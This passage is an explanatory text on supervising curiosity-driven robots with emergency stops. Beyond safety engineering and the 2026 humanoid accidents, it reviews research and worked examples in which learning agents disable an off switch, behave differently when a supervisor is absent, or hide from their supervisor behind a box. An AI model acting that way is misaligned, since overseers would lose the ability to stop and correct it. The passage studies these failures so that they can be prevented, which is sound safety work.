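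A person could say "Leo, try to…" and name an action and an object, or point out a result worth remembering. The request made Leo more likely to explore, and when it did, it tried the suggested action first. But it might still decide to practise something else, because the system treated the request as what Thomaz and Breazeal call "a suggestion rather than an interrupt".

In *Learning from human teachers with Socially Guided Exploration*, Breazeal and Thomaz compared two sessions in which the robot Leo took about 50 actions with a toy box whose lid opened only when its light was green. Alone, Leo learned four tasks: opening the box, closing it, and turning the light green or red. It learned each only for the exact situation in which it had first seen it. With a human partner, Leo created six tasks, five of them from actions the partner suggested. The partner also moved the box around, and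 Leo learned that it could open the box wherever the box was. This comparison is weak evidence because there was only one session of each kind. In a further experiment with non-expert teachers, Breazeal and Thomaz found that guidance gave a more focused and efficient set of tasks, while exploring alone gave a broader one.

A person supervising a curious robot arm may welcome a narrower range of activity. Suggesting the blocks, or moving them to the middle of the table, keeps the arm busy away from the edge, so it needs less guarding. Unlike most robot arms, Leo also showed its partner where its curiosity was heading, by making a surprised face for two or three seconds when something new had caught its attention.

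Suggestions work because the robot weighs them against its own drives, but this means it may not follow them, so they can't be relied on to protect anyone. If a technician's sleeve is caught in the gripper, the robot may not act on the suggestion "try the blocks". The technician needs a command that overrides the robot's curiosity.

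## Putting a person at the kill switch

The technician with the caught sleeve needs a kill switch, a hand-operated device that stops the robot no matter what its policy commands. Safety standards call it an emergency stop, and it usually has a large red button. The industrial robot maker ABB defines an emergency stop as a state that overrides all the robot's other controls, cuts power to its motors and lasts until somebody resets it by hand.

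### What happens when someone presses it

A moving arm has momentum, so it can keep moving after its power is cut. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three kinds of stop. The uses in the last column come from Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, written for people who install the company's arms.

| Stop category | What happens to the motors | What the arm does | Typical use |
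|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They lose power at once | The brakes grab each joint, and the arm may leave its path | A fault, or a safety limit exceeded |
| 1 | They slow the arm down, then lose power | It follows its path to a standstill | Emergency stop |
| 2 | They slow the arm down and keep their power | It holds its position | A pause, for example when somebody breaks a light beam |

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, but it is rough. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints keep turning from inertia when the power is cut, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can stray from its path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against using category 0 unless unavoidable, because it wears out the joint brakes.

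Category 1 avoids most of this, but it requires the motors and their controller to keep working for a fraction of a second longer. ABB's emergency stops default to category 0, although the company prefers category 1. Category 2 cannot serve as an emergency stop, because the motors still have power and a fault could set the arm moving again.

A technician watching a curious robot will have doubts about it many times a day, and the red emergency stop button is poorly suited to such frequent use. Universal Robots says it shouldn't be part of a daily routine. On an ABB robot, somebody has to reset the button and then switch the motors back on. It makes sense to give the technician a second button that triggers a category 2 pause, and to agree that anyone who can't decide between the two presses the red one. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* likewise requires every robot system to have a protective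 stop and an independent emergency stop.

Stopping the arm doesn't free whatever it has trapped. If the gripper has pinned a finger against the table, the brakes will keep the finger pinned, and a category 2 stop will hold it there under power. ABB's emergency stop disconnects everything except the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand, so a colleague can still release them and move the arm off the finger. But an arm can drop under its own weight when its brakes are released. Whoever supervises the robot should practise releasing the brakes and moving the arm before the first training run.

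### Keeping the policy out of the circuit

A stop built in software can fail or act late. The button sends a message to the learning program, which then commands zero movement, but the program might crash while the arm is still carrying out its last command, or it might be busy with a training update for half a second. If the message goes to the policy itself, it becomes an input that the neural network may never have received before, and nobody can be certain how the network will respond.

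A kill switch needs its own wiring. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes dedicated safety inputs on the controller that trigger a stop directly. Current normally flows through the button until someone presses it, so a severed cable also stops the robot. Universal Robots runs its safety functions on two independent channels that monitor each other, so a single fault can't disable them.

The learning program shouldn't be able to reset the stop or raise the speed limit. ISO 10218-1:2025, the current safety standard for makers of industrial robots, helps by allowing only one source at a time to command the robot. While someone is controlling the robot through the teach pendant, a hand-held control unit, no outside program can start a movement, including a policy running on a laboratory computer. On Universal Robots' arms, the pendant can always take control back from such a policy.

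### Robots that can fall over

An arm bolted to a table stays where it is when the power goes off. A walking robot stays upright only by correcting its balance many times a second, and a category 0 stop ends the corrections. Its legs fold if the joints go limp, and if brakes lock the joints, the robot topples unless its weight happens to be over its feet.

A rigid pole of height $L$ that tips over from upright hits the floor with its top moving at

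$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.3 m, roughly that of the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, this gives 6.2 m/s. A limp robot crumples and should land less hard, but the G1 weighs about 32 kg, according to Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. Anyone standing within a body length of it is in the way.

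A category 1 stop would let the robot crouch or sit before losing power, but crouching takes a working balance controller. That controller is often a learned policy, perhaps the same one that made the supervisor reach for the button. A separate, fixed program could lower the robot instead, with a timer that cuts the power after two seconds whether or not the robot has finished. A simpler option is to hang the robot from an overhead frame while it learns, so that the frame holds it up when the power is cut.

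Cutting the power has almost no downside once the robot is on the ground. In February 2026, a G1 lost its balance during a show in China, fell, and flailed its arms and legs. A man, reportedly its operator, rushed in to hold it and was kicked in the nose, which bled, according to Kenh14's *Robot hình người của Trung Quốc mất kiểm soát*. Eren Chen, who posted the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company, blamed a policy trained by reinforcement learning to do whatever it takes to stand up again. His explanation appears to be unconfirmed. If he is right, the policy was doing what its training had rewarded, and only something outside the policy could have stopped it. A remote switch would have let the operator cut the power from a few metres away.

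### How far a robot travels before it stops

A kill switch takes effect only after a person has noticed the danger and pressed it. If the robot moves at speed $v$ and brakes evenly, the distance it covers in the meantime is

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{reaction}} + t_{\text{switch}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,t_{\text{braking}}$$

A robot that brakes evenly averages half its original speed while braking, so the stopping distance includes only half the braking time multiplied by that speed. If the person takes 0.7 s to react, the switch takes 0.05 s to work and braking takes 0.3 s, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.75 m before it begins to slow and another 0.15 m while braking, or 0.9 m in all. At 0.25 m/s, it travels about 0.23 m.

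The reaction time is the least certain of these numbers. Drivers who expect to brake need roughly 0.7 s, while drivers taken by surprise need about twice as long. A supervisor with a thumb already on the button, watching for one particular danger, resembles the first group. After an uneventful hour, the same supervisor may resemble the second. The braking time depends on the arm, its load and its speed, but unlike the reaction time, it can be limited by design. On Universal Robots' arms, the installer can set a maximum stopping time and stopping distance as safety functions.

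Automatic sensors react much faster than a person. A safety mat, for example, stops the robot when somebody steps on it. The response time Microsoft wants from its mats is evidently meant to be a tenth of a second. The table shows how far the robot travels in each case, with the same switching and braking times.

| Robot's speed | Person ready (0.7 s) | Person surprised (1.5 s) | Safety mat (0.1 s) |
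|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 9 cm | 17 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 23 cm | 43 cm | 8 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 45 cm | 85 cm | 15 cm |
| 1 m/s | 90 cm | 170 cm | 30 cm |
| 2 m/s | 180 cm | 340 cm | 60 cm |

Suppose the technician reaches in to replace a block and the gripper is 20 cm from their hand. A colleague at the switch can protect the hand only if the colleague is ready and the arm is moving slower than about 0.22 m/s. That is close to 0.25 m/s, the usual limit for an industrial arm in manual mode when somebody is working beside it. An arm that makes 20 decisions a second makes 15 more between the first sign of trouble and the brakes engaging.

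### Slow dangers and single blows

With these figures, an alert supervisor needs 1.05 seconds after the first visible sign of danger to bring the robot to a standstill. Whether a person can guard against a hazard depends mainly on whether it gives that much warning.

Many hazards develop slowly enough for a supervisor to stop the robot in time. An arm may nudge a glass towards the edge of a table over several pushes, or run its shoulder into the end of a cable again and again, as the iCub did. Anyone watching the temperature of an overheating motor has minutes of warning. Even a squeeze may be slow enough. If the force on a trapped finger grows by 10 N every second, it rises by 7.5 N during the 0.75 seconds that the supervisor's reaction and the switch take together, which is unpleasant but probably not enough to cause an injury.

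A blow is different because its first sign may be the contact itself. Contact force can jump within a twentieth of a second, faster than anyone can press a button, and a curious arm gives few clues in advance. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes in its technical manual that an industrial robot moves predictably as long as its workpiece and surroundings stay the same, though rare movements in a complicated program can still surprise people. A curious robot is less predictable because it keeps changing both its surroundings and its habits.

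Protection against blows therefore has to be in place before the arm moves. Universal Robots' arms can limit the speed and force of the tool and the elbow, and the installer can define up to eight planes that the arm may not cross. The arms also store a second, stricter set of limits that a safety input can switch on. A laser scanner connected to that input could slow the arm whenever somebody comes near and let it explore at full speed the rest of the time. A robot that learns around the clock could do most of its exploring at night, behind a locked door.

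Force limits are based on measurements of people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, lists the force and pressure at which contact with a robot becomes painful, and much of its content is now in ISO 10218. But even a weak arm can injure somebody with what it holds, such as a shard of broken glass. OSHA warns that even robots that lift only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous ways.

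### The humanoid accidents of 2026

In June 2026, a G1 robot in a clown wig performed martial arts for a crowd in Xinjiang, in north-west China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), which draws on the Yonhap news agency, reports that a kindergarten boy leaned in close during a spinning kick and the robot's foot hit him in the abdomen. He doubled up in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. Libero Quotidiano's *Il robot G1 di Unitree colpisce un bimbo con un calcio rotante* attributes the accident to the lack of barriers and the robot being too close to its audience.

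No operator could have prevented that kick by pressing a switch after it began. Even at 3 m/s, the foot would have travelled 2.25 m, further than the robot's leg can reach, before an alert operator's press took effect. A safety mat might not have helped either, since Microsoft's guidance is to use mats that detect a weight of 30 kg, and a child of that age weighs around 20 kg. A rope two metres from the robot would probably have been enough.

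Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 N and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 N is only the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. Ta Nea reports a joint torque of more than 100 Nm for the robot. At the end of a 0.6 m leg, that torque produces a steady push of about 170 N, and a moving foot can briefly exert more on impact. The published figure of 100 N may well be too low.

Lim also mentions a March accident at a festival in Shanxi, where a G1 swung its arm during a dance and injured a child. Together with the February fall, that makes three injuries in about four months. All three robots were performing routines their operators had chosen in advance, and none was exploring or collecting a curiosity reward. The accidents are evidence about distance and speed, but not about how often a curious humanoid would hurt someone. They show that a robot can injure bystanders even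 when somebody knows exactly which movement comes next, an advantage the supervisor of a curious robot doesn't have.

Laboratories may have similar near misses that are less visible. According to Kenh14, a whistleblower from the American company Figure AI described a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, leaving a deep dent in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee. This is one person's allegation, but if it is accurate, only luck kept the employee from being hit.

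### Watching for hours

Attention fades sooner during a long watch than most people expect. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why wartime radar operators missed signals. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

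A robot arm is easier to see than a pointer's double step, so these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a workshop. But they are discouraging even if only partly right. Someone who misses a quarter of dangerous movements has about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row. Changing supervisors every half-hour should help, as should giving them a task, such as noting what the robot is handling.

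Another remedy is to reverse the default, so that the robot moves only while somebody is allowing it to. With a three-position enabling device, the robot can move only while a person holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze hard, as people do when startled. It also stops if the supervisor faints or drops the device.

A person can hold the enabling device without paying attention to the robot, and nobody could hold it for the 23 days that SelMo's arm spent moving. It is best to use the device for the dangerous minutes when the technician is within the robot's reach, and a barrier the rest of the time.

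### Stopping a robot that was doing fine

Supervisors also stop robots that are in no danger. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a model of what the person believes about the robot.

For every state $x$ the robot might be in, there is a value $V(x)$, which is the closest it would come to an obstacle if it did its best to avoid it from then on. If $V(x)$ is positive, the robot can still save itself. The supervisor can't see $V$, so they rely on a mental estimate $V_S$, based on their own idea of how quickly the robot turns and brakes. They intervene when

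$$V_S(x) \le \mu + w$$

where $\mu$ is a safety margin and $w$ is random error in each judgement. If the supervisor thinks the robot is clumsier than it is, they will intervene while $V(x)$ is still comfortably positive.

If the example arm always turns back 10 cm from a shelf, but the technician believes it needs 30 cm to stop, the technician will press the button on every approach. Better training is one solution, but McPherson and colleagues propose changing the robot instead, so that it turns back where the supervisor expects it to. If the arm normally turned back at 35 cm, the technician would have no reason to worry about ordinary approaches. An arm that came closer than 30 cm would then almost certainly have failed to detect the shelf, so stopping it would be correct.

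In one experiment, 12 people supervised simulated vehicles that drove back and forth among ten obstacles. Each participant first steered a vehicle for a minute, then showed where they would step in as one approached an obstacle, and the researchers fitted a boundary to those choices. In the main task, the vehicles failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. Participants could remove an obstacle, but doing so lost them half as many points as a crash.

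| Where the vehicles turned away | Needless interventions per trial |
|---|---|
| As late as they safely could | 12.54 |
| At the participant's own boundary | 7.31 |
| As if every obstacle were twice its size | 4.68 |

Matching the participant's boundary clearly helped, but simply keeping well away from everything did at least as well, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The study was small, participants had only points at stake, and their trust in the robots didn't measurably improve. Keeping well away from everything would also hinder a curious arm in a way it didn't hinder these vehicles, because most of the arm's learning happens near objects. A reasonable compromise is to keep the arm well away from whatever the supervisor is protecting and let it approach the blocks freely.

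The study excluded participants whose boundary was less cautious than the true one. A laboratory should worry most about these people, because someone who overestimates how quickly an arm can stop will press the button too late. Anyone who will supervise the arm should first see it make an emergency stop at full speed.

### Does it look curious or broken?

Curiosity makes it harder for a supervisor to judge what a robot is trying to do and where it is heading. In *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020) showed videos of a small wheeled robot to 264 people in three online surveys. In the videos, a man asked the robot to check what was in one of eight boxes, and sometimes it also looked into a box he hadn't mentioned. The researchers based this behaviour on a model that rewards the robot for delivering the answer and adds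 a curiosity reward for each unchecked box it inspects. When the curiosity reward is larger, the robot inspects every box before it reports back.

Viewers rated the robot that made a detour as more curious and less competent. In the third survey, its competence rating fell from 4.36 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Some viewers thought it had made an error, and others said it had got distracted. One no longer trusted its report because it might have mixed up the boxes. When the robot explained that it had checked the extra box because the information might be useful, its competence rating rose to 3.76. When it said it had been curious, the rating rose only to 3.58.

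These viewers had no kill switch, and the robot was harmlessly looking into a box. But a supervisor who mistakes exploration for a malfunction will stop the robot needlessly. Worse, one who has learned to dismiss odd behaviour as curiosity may ignore a real malfunction. The robot in the videos gave its explanation after it moved, but an explanation would help a supervisor only if it came before. A screen showing the arm's next planned movement, and the uncertainty in its world model's prediction of the result, would let the supervisor compare the plan with what the arm then does.

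In one video shown in the second survey, the robot detoured to a rubbish bin, where it tilted its head and beeped. Only 13 of the 72 participants mentioned the bin when they described what they had seen. The others may have noticed it and thought it not worth writing down, but people watching for one kind of event easily overlook another.

### One person, several robots

Watching one robot all day is expensive, so laboratories want each person to watch several. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case, now nearly three years old, in which Google DeepMind ran 53 robots over seven months in four office buildings, with more than 20 in use at once at peak. The robots were arms on wheeled bases. A language model proposed things for each robot to try, based on a description of what was in front of it, and the project aimed to collect as varied a set of experiences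 as possible. The robots had no curiosity reward, but supervising them was similar to supervising robots that do, because nobody knew in the morning what they would attempt in the afternoon.

Each person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place. The language model had written rules, including one against tasks involving people or animals and another against sharp objects. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that such models offer no guarantee of safety even with good instructions, so they added ordinary precautions:

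- A robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold.
- A physical button could disengage any robot at once.
- At least one person had every robot in view, unless a barrier surrounded the workspace.
- Staff removed objects that a robot couldn't handle safely.

In its public summary, Google DeepMind (2024) said that a supervisor with a deactivation switch kept all active robots in sight, but it left out the exception for barriers.

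A supervisor can have five robots in sight without watching all of them. Looking at each for two seconds in turn leaves every robot unwatched for eight seconds out of ten, in which time a robot moving at 0.25 m/s can travel two metres. With eight robots, the gap is 14 seconds. In AutoRT, supervisors also sometimes had to steer a robot by hand. They did so in 3,060 of about 77,000 attempts, each time leaving less attention for the other robots.

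The ratio worked, to the extent it did, because the force limit and the cleared workspace dealt with sudden dangers and left the slow ones to the supervisor. The ratio describes how one company staffed its fleet and shouldn't be read as a safe limit for other robots. For the example arm, with a technician reaching in and out, one supervisor per robot is the right place to start.

Newer and faster robots depend even more on being separated from people. In 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It had its own lane and a human crew behind it in case something broke (Barez, 2026, *AI robots can go rogue*). At its average speed of about 7 m/s, it would have covered more than five metres before a crew member's button press took effect, so other people had to rely on the lane for protection.

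### What the rules require

Part 1 of ISO 10218 applies to the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 applies to the integrator, who turns the robot into a working installation. Some laboratories don't realize that an arm without a gripper counts as an unfinished machine, and that whoever attaches the gripper becomes responsible for the risk assessment. For a curiosity-driven arm, the hazard list drawn up before training is a good starting point for that assessment.

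The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. According to Universal Robots, it raises the number of explicitly defined safety functions from 4 to 15 and makes three-position enabling devices compulsory. It also requires makers to assess whether a cyberattack could make the robot unsafe and, if so, to prevent unauthorised changes to its settings. The same precautions should help stop a buggy learning program from changing the speed limits. Arms already in use can continue under their old certificates.

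Another change is that a robot must be in either manual or automatic mode, which affects anyone who trains one by hand. In manual mode, the robot moves only while somebody holds the enabling device, and in automatic mode it needs whatever safeguards the risk assessment requires. Curiosity-driven exploration with a person leaning over the table doesn't fit easily into either mode. The cleanest solution is to treat exploration as automatic operation behind a barrier or scanner, and to make the robot stop before anyone reaches in.

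Walking robots don't yet have an equivalent standard. ISO has been working on one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It will have to address the fact that cutting these robots' power can make them fall. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that the use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

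In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a control system that changes its own behaviour through learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A manufacturer selling a curiosity-driven robot with no set task would therefore need to define its permitted activity as well as its permitted space.

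The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for a humanoid, because a button that made a 32 kg robot fall onto a bystander would not meet the requirement. Overseers must also be made aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

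The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the Machinery Regulation exempts machines made specially for temporary use in laboratories. Many curiosity-driven robots will qualify for these exemptions, although their owners still have ordinary duties towards employees. The people most likely to stand next to an exploring robot may therefore have to write their own rules for the kill switch, including who holds it, for how long, and how fast the robot may move while someone is holding it.

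## Checking what a stop teaches the robot

Pressing the kill switch halts the arm and also adds an event to the data the arm learns from. The learning program stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If a technician stops the arm halfway through a reach towards the table edge, someone has to decide what to store for that step. Depending on that choice, the arm may learn to avoid the edge or the technician.

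### Four ways to record a stop

Suppose the example arm earns a curiosity reward of 1 per step in the middle of its table, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The future is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Some less familiar blocks near the edge earn 1.2 per step, which would be worth 12 if nobody interfered, but a supervisor stops the arm there on 10% of steps. (Real curiosity rewards fade, and constant ones keep the arithmetic simple.)

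| What the program does with a stop | Estimated value of playing near the edge | Where the arm plays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the step | 12 | Near the edge |
| Ends the run | 6.3 | In the middle |
| Subtracts a penalty of 1, then carries on | 11 | Near the edge |
| Subtracts a penalty of 5, then carries on | 7 | In the middle |
| Logs "stand still" as the arm's own choice | 12 with some algorithms, less with others | Depends on the algorithm |

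These figures, and what follows about curious learners, are inferences from the reward formulas unless a named study tested them.

Deleting the step doesn't penalize the arm, but the world model never learns how the reach would have turned out. Its forecasts stay poor, so a disagreement reward stays high and the arm keeps returning to the same reach. Deletion also skews the data. If the arm pushes the glass ten times and the technician stops three pushes because the glass is about to fall, the seven remaining records all show a glass that stayed on the table. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) likewise warns that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

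When the run ends, the arm loses all its future reward, which is worth 10, even though nobody set a penalty. Curious game players learned to avoid dying for a similar reason. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses this effect on purpose, for learners that have a task. Its emergency stop ends the run with no further reward whenever the learner leaves the set of states that an expert would visit. In simulated tests, learners needed far less experience and ended up only slightly worse at the task. If the expert's chances of visiting each forbidden state add up to $\xi$, and a run lasts $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the best policy that respects the stops earns at most $\xi H$ less than the expert. For $\xi = 0.01$ and 100 steps, it loses at most 1 out of a possible 100.

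This only works while the robot's future has positive value. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that heads for shutdown because its reward is zero there and negative everywhere else. A curious arm with a strict impact penalty could end up doing the same. If its rewards average −0.2 per step, its future is worth −2, so it does better by being stopped.

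In the example, any explicit penalty below 2 leaves the edge more attractive than the middle. Whoever sets the penalty would have to know how much curiosity reward the arm gets at the edge, which changes as the arm learns.

### Avoiding the edge or avoiding the supervisor

Ending the run and the larger penalty both give the useful result, an arm that stays in the middle of the table. But with the same numbers, the arm should learn to hide if it can push a cardboard box into the supervisor's line of sight in one step that earns nothing. Behind the box, it can play near the edge without being stopped, which is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, compared with 10 for staying in the middle. A curious arm pushes boxes around anyway, so nobody has to program this, and the arm only has to find out once that the box prevents the stops.

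Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested a simpler version in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using two learning algorithms in small simulated grids. An agent could reach its goal by a long route or a short cut, but it lost 30 points for taking the short cut if a supervisor was present. The supervisor was present in half of the runs, and the agent could observe whether the supervisor was there. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was away. These agents had a task reward, but the penalty would work the same way on a curiosity reward.

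A stop can also be rewarding in itself. Suppose the arm commands its gripper to move 8 cm and a supervisor stops it at the start in half of all attempts. If the program stores the command along with the result, the best forecast is 4 cm and the squared error is 16 every time, as for the block with the loose weight. An arm rewarded for prediction error could then start provoking its supervisor into stopping it. If a stop ends the run, the loss of future reward would outweigh this incentive only while that future reward is large.

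Logging the stop as the arm's own choice removes most of the surprise. The record shows a command to stand still and an arm that stood still, which the world model can easily predict. How this record changes the policy depends on the learning algorithm.

### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong asked how to interrupt a learning robot repeatedly without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These shutdowns cut the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

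Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi^{INT}$ the one it must follow when interrupted, such as standing still, its actual behaviour is

$$\theta I\,\pi^{INT} + (1-\theta I)\,\pi$$

Here $I$ is 1 when somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the probability that a press takes effect. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Formally, its own policy $\pi$ still becomes as good, in the long run, as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold as $\theta$ rises towards 1, whenever the interruptions come and whatever they make the robot do.

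Whether a robot has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of future reward and move it towards a target after each step:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the robot actually took next. If a supervisor forced it to stand still, the low value of standing still drags down the estimate for the step before, and the robot learns to avoid places where people stop it. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the robot took it, so a forced stop leaves the target unchanged.

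Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that Sarsa lacks the property. One course of action is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. Another is worth 1.8 and never leads to an interruption, so Sarsa learns to prefer it. Their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, draws $a'$ from the robot's own policy when computing the target, even if the supervisor forced a different action.

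The proofs also limit how often interruptions succeed, because a robot that people always stop in the same place can't learn what lies beyond it. One schedule that works is

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. Nobody should install a kill switch like that. A switch that always works may leave the arm ignorant of what lies past the table edge, which is a loss the supervisor should be happy to accept.

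The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also make two assumptions that fit a curious robot badly. They assume that the world has no traps and that the reward for an action in a given state follows a fixed rule, whereas a curiosity reward fades. The mechanism should work for a curious robot because the target still ignores the forced action, but the proofs don't guarantee it.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback, which is that the robot ignores the useful lesson of a stop along with the harmful one. In the example, the edge is still worth 12, so the arm will keep going there and the supervisor will have to keep stopping it. Something else has to make the arm cautious, such as a safety limit or a Blocker trained on the recorded stops.

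### The off-switch environment

Leike and colleagues also built a test of interruptibility. A simulated agent had to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the run ended. It could disable the interruption first by taking a longer route. Of the two algorithms tested, A2C learned to do this, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow's result required changing its code slightly so that it learned from the action the agent had carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

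Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the usual explanation for these 2017 results doesn't identify the deciding factor. That explanation was that Rainbow, like Q-learning, can learn about one policy while following another, whereas A2C learns only about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on versions of two of the grid worlds. In the second, the agent could drink whisky on the way to its goal, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random.

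| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward | Yes | No |

Both versions of Sarsa learn about the policy they follow, yet they behave in opposite ways. Their behavior depends on whether the learning rule accounts for the difference between the chosen action and the executed one.

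The whisky column is a concern for anyone running a physical robot because whisky stands for damage, which, like a supervisor's stop, makes a robot do something other than what its policy chose. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's stops will by default also ignore a bent wrist. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can avoid this by choosing what to record. For the arm, the designer would store the executed action after a supervisor's stop and the commanded action when a damaged joint distorts the movement. The log must therefore include both actions for every step and a mark for each stop.

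### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a robot ignore stops when it learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that gains from being switched off. The robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot is considering a push that it believes has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Being off is worth 0.

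| The robot's choice | If the push is good | If the push is bad | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The off switch is worth 4 to this robot because the person will use it only when the push is bad. The robot would lose that benefit by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, a robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it strictly loses if it considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

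People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the push is good or bad, letting them decide is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than pushing without asking as long as $e$ is below 40%. But a robot that is 95% sure the push is good will defer only to somebody who errs less than 5% of the time, and a completely certain robot only to somebody who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should be confident about its job and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

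They also work out the case where the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot's gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where $\dot\pi$ measures how sharply the person's willingness to let the robot proceed rises as the action gets better, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is uncertain and the person's decisions track what is good for them. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, though, because it would then be useless.

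Later work covers other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must be uncertain. But an uncertain robot won't always leave its switch alone, as the 40% threshold in the example shows.

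A mistaken model of the person is harder to deal with. If a programming error reverses the sign of the reward, the robot may treat a press as evidence that it should carry on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that robots of this general kind need not obey a shutdown command when their representation of the reward is wrong. The robot could check how well its model has predicted people's instructions so far, but the same paper notes that a programming error can still leave it with a faulty world model. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which such a robot does shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. A nervous technician standing behind the arm violates both, because they may stop it needlessly and the robot doesn't know what they have seen.

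### A robot that is only curious

The off-switch argument doesn't apply to a robot whose only reward is curiosity. The robot isn't uncertain about what people want, because their wishes don't enter its reward. It therefore learns nothing from a press about whether the reach was worth making. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover this case when they replace the person with a chance event, such as lightning. Letting the event decide is then never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. For the example arm, a 20% chance of a run-ending stop reduces the value of its future from 10 to 8, so it would gain 2 by disabling the switch.

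This incentive matters only if the arm can affect the button, and it can't discover a way to do that if the button is out of reach and has its own wiring. A curious robot will probably try whatever it can reach, so moving the button is more dependable than adjusting the reward.

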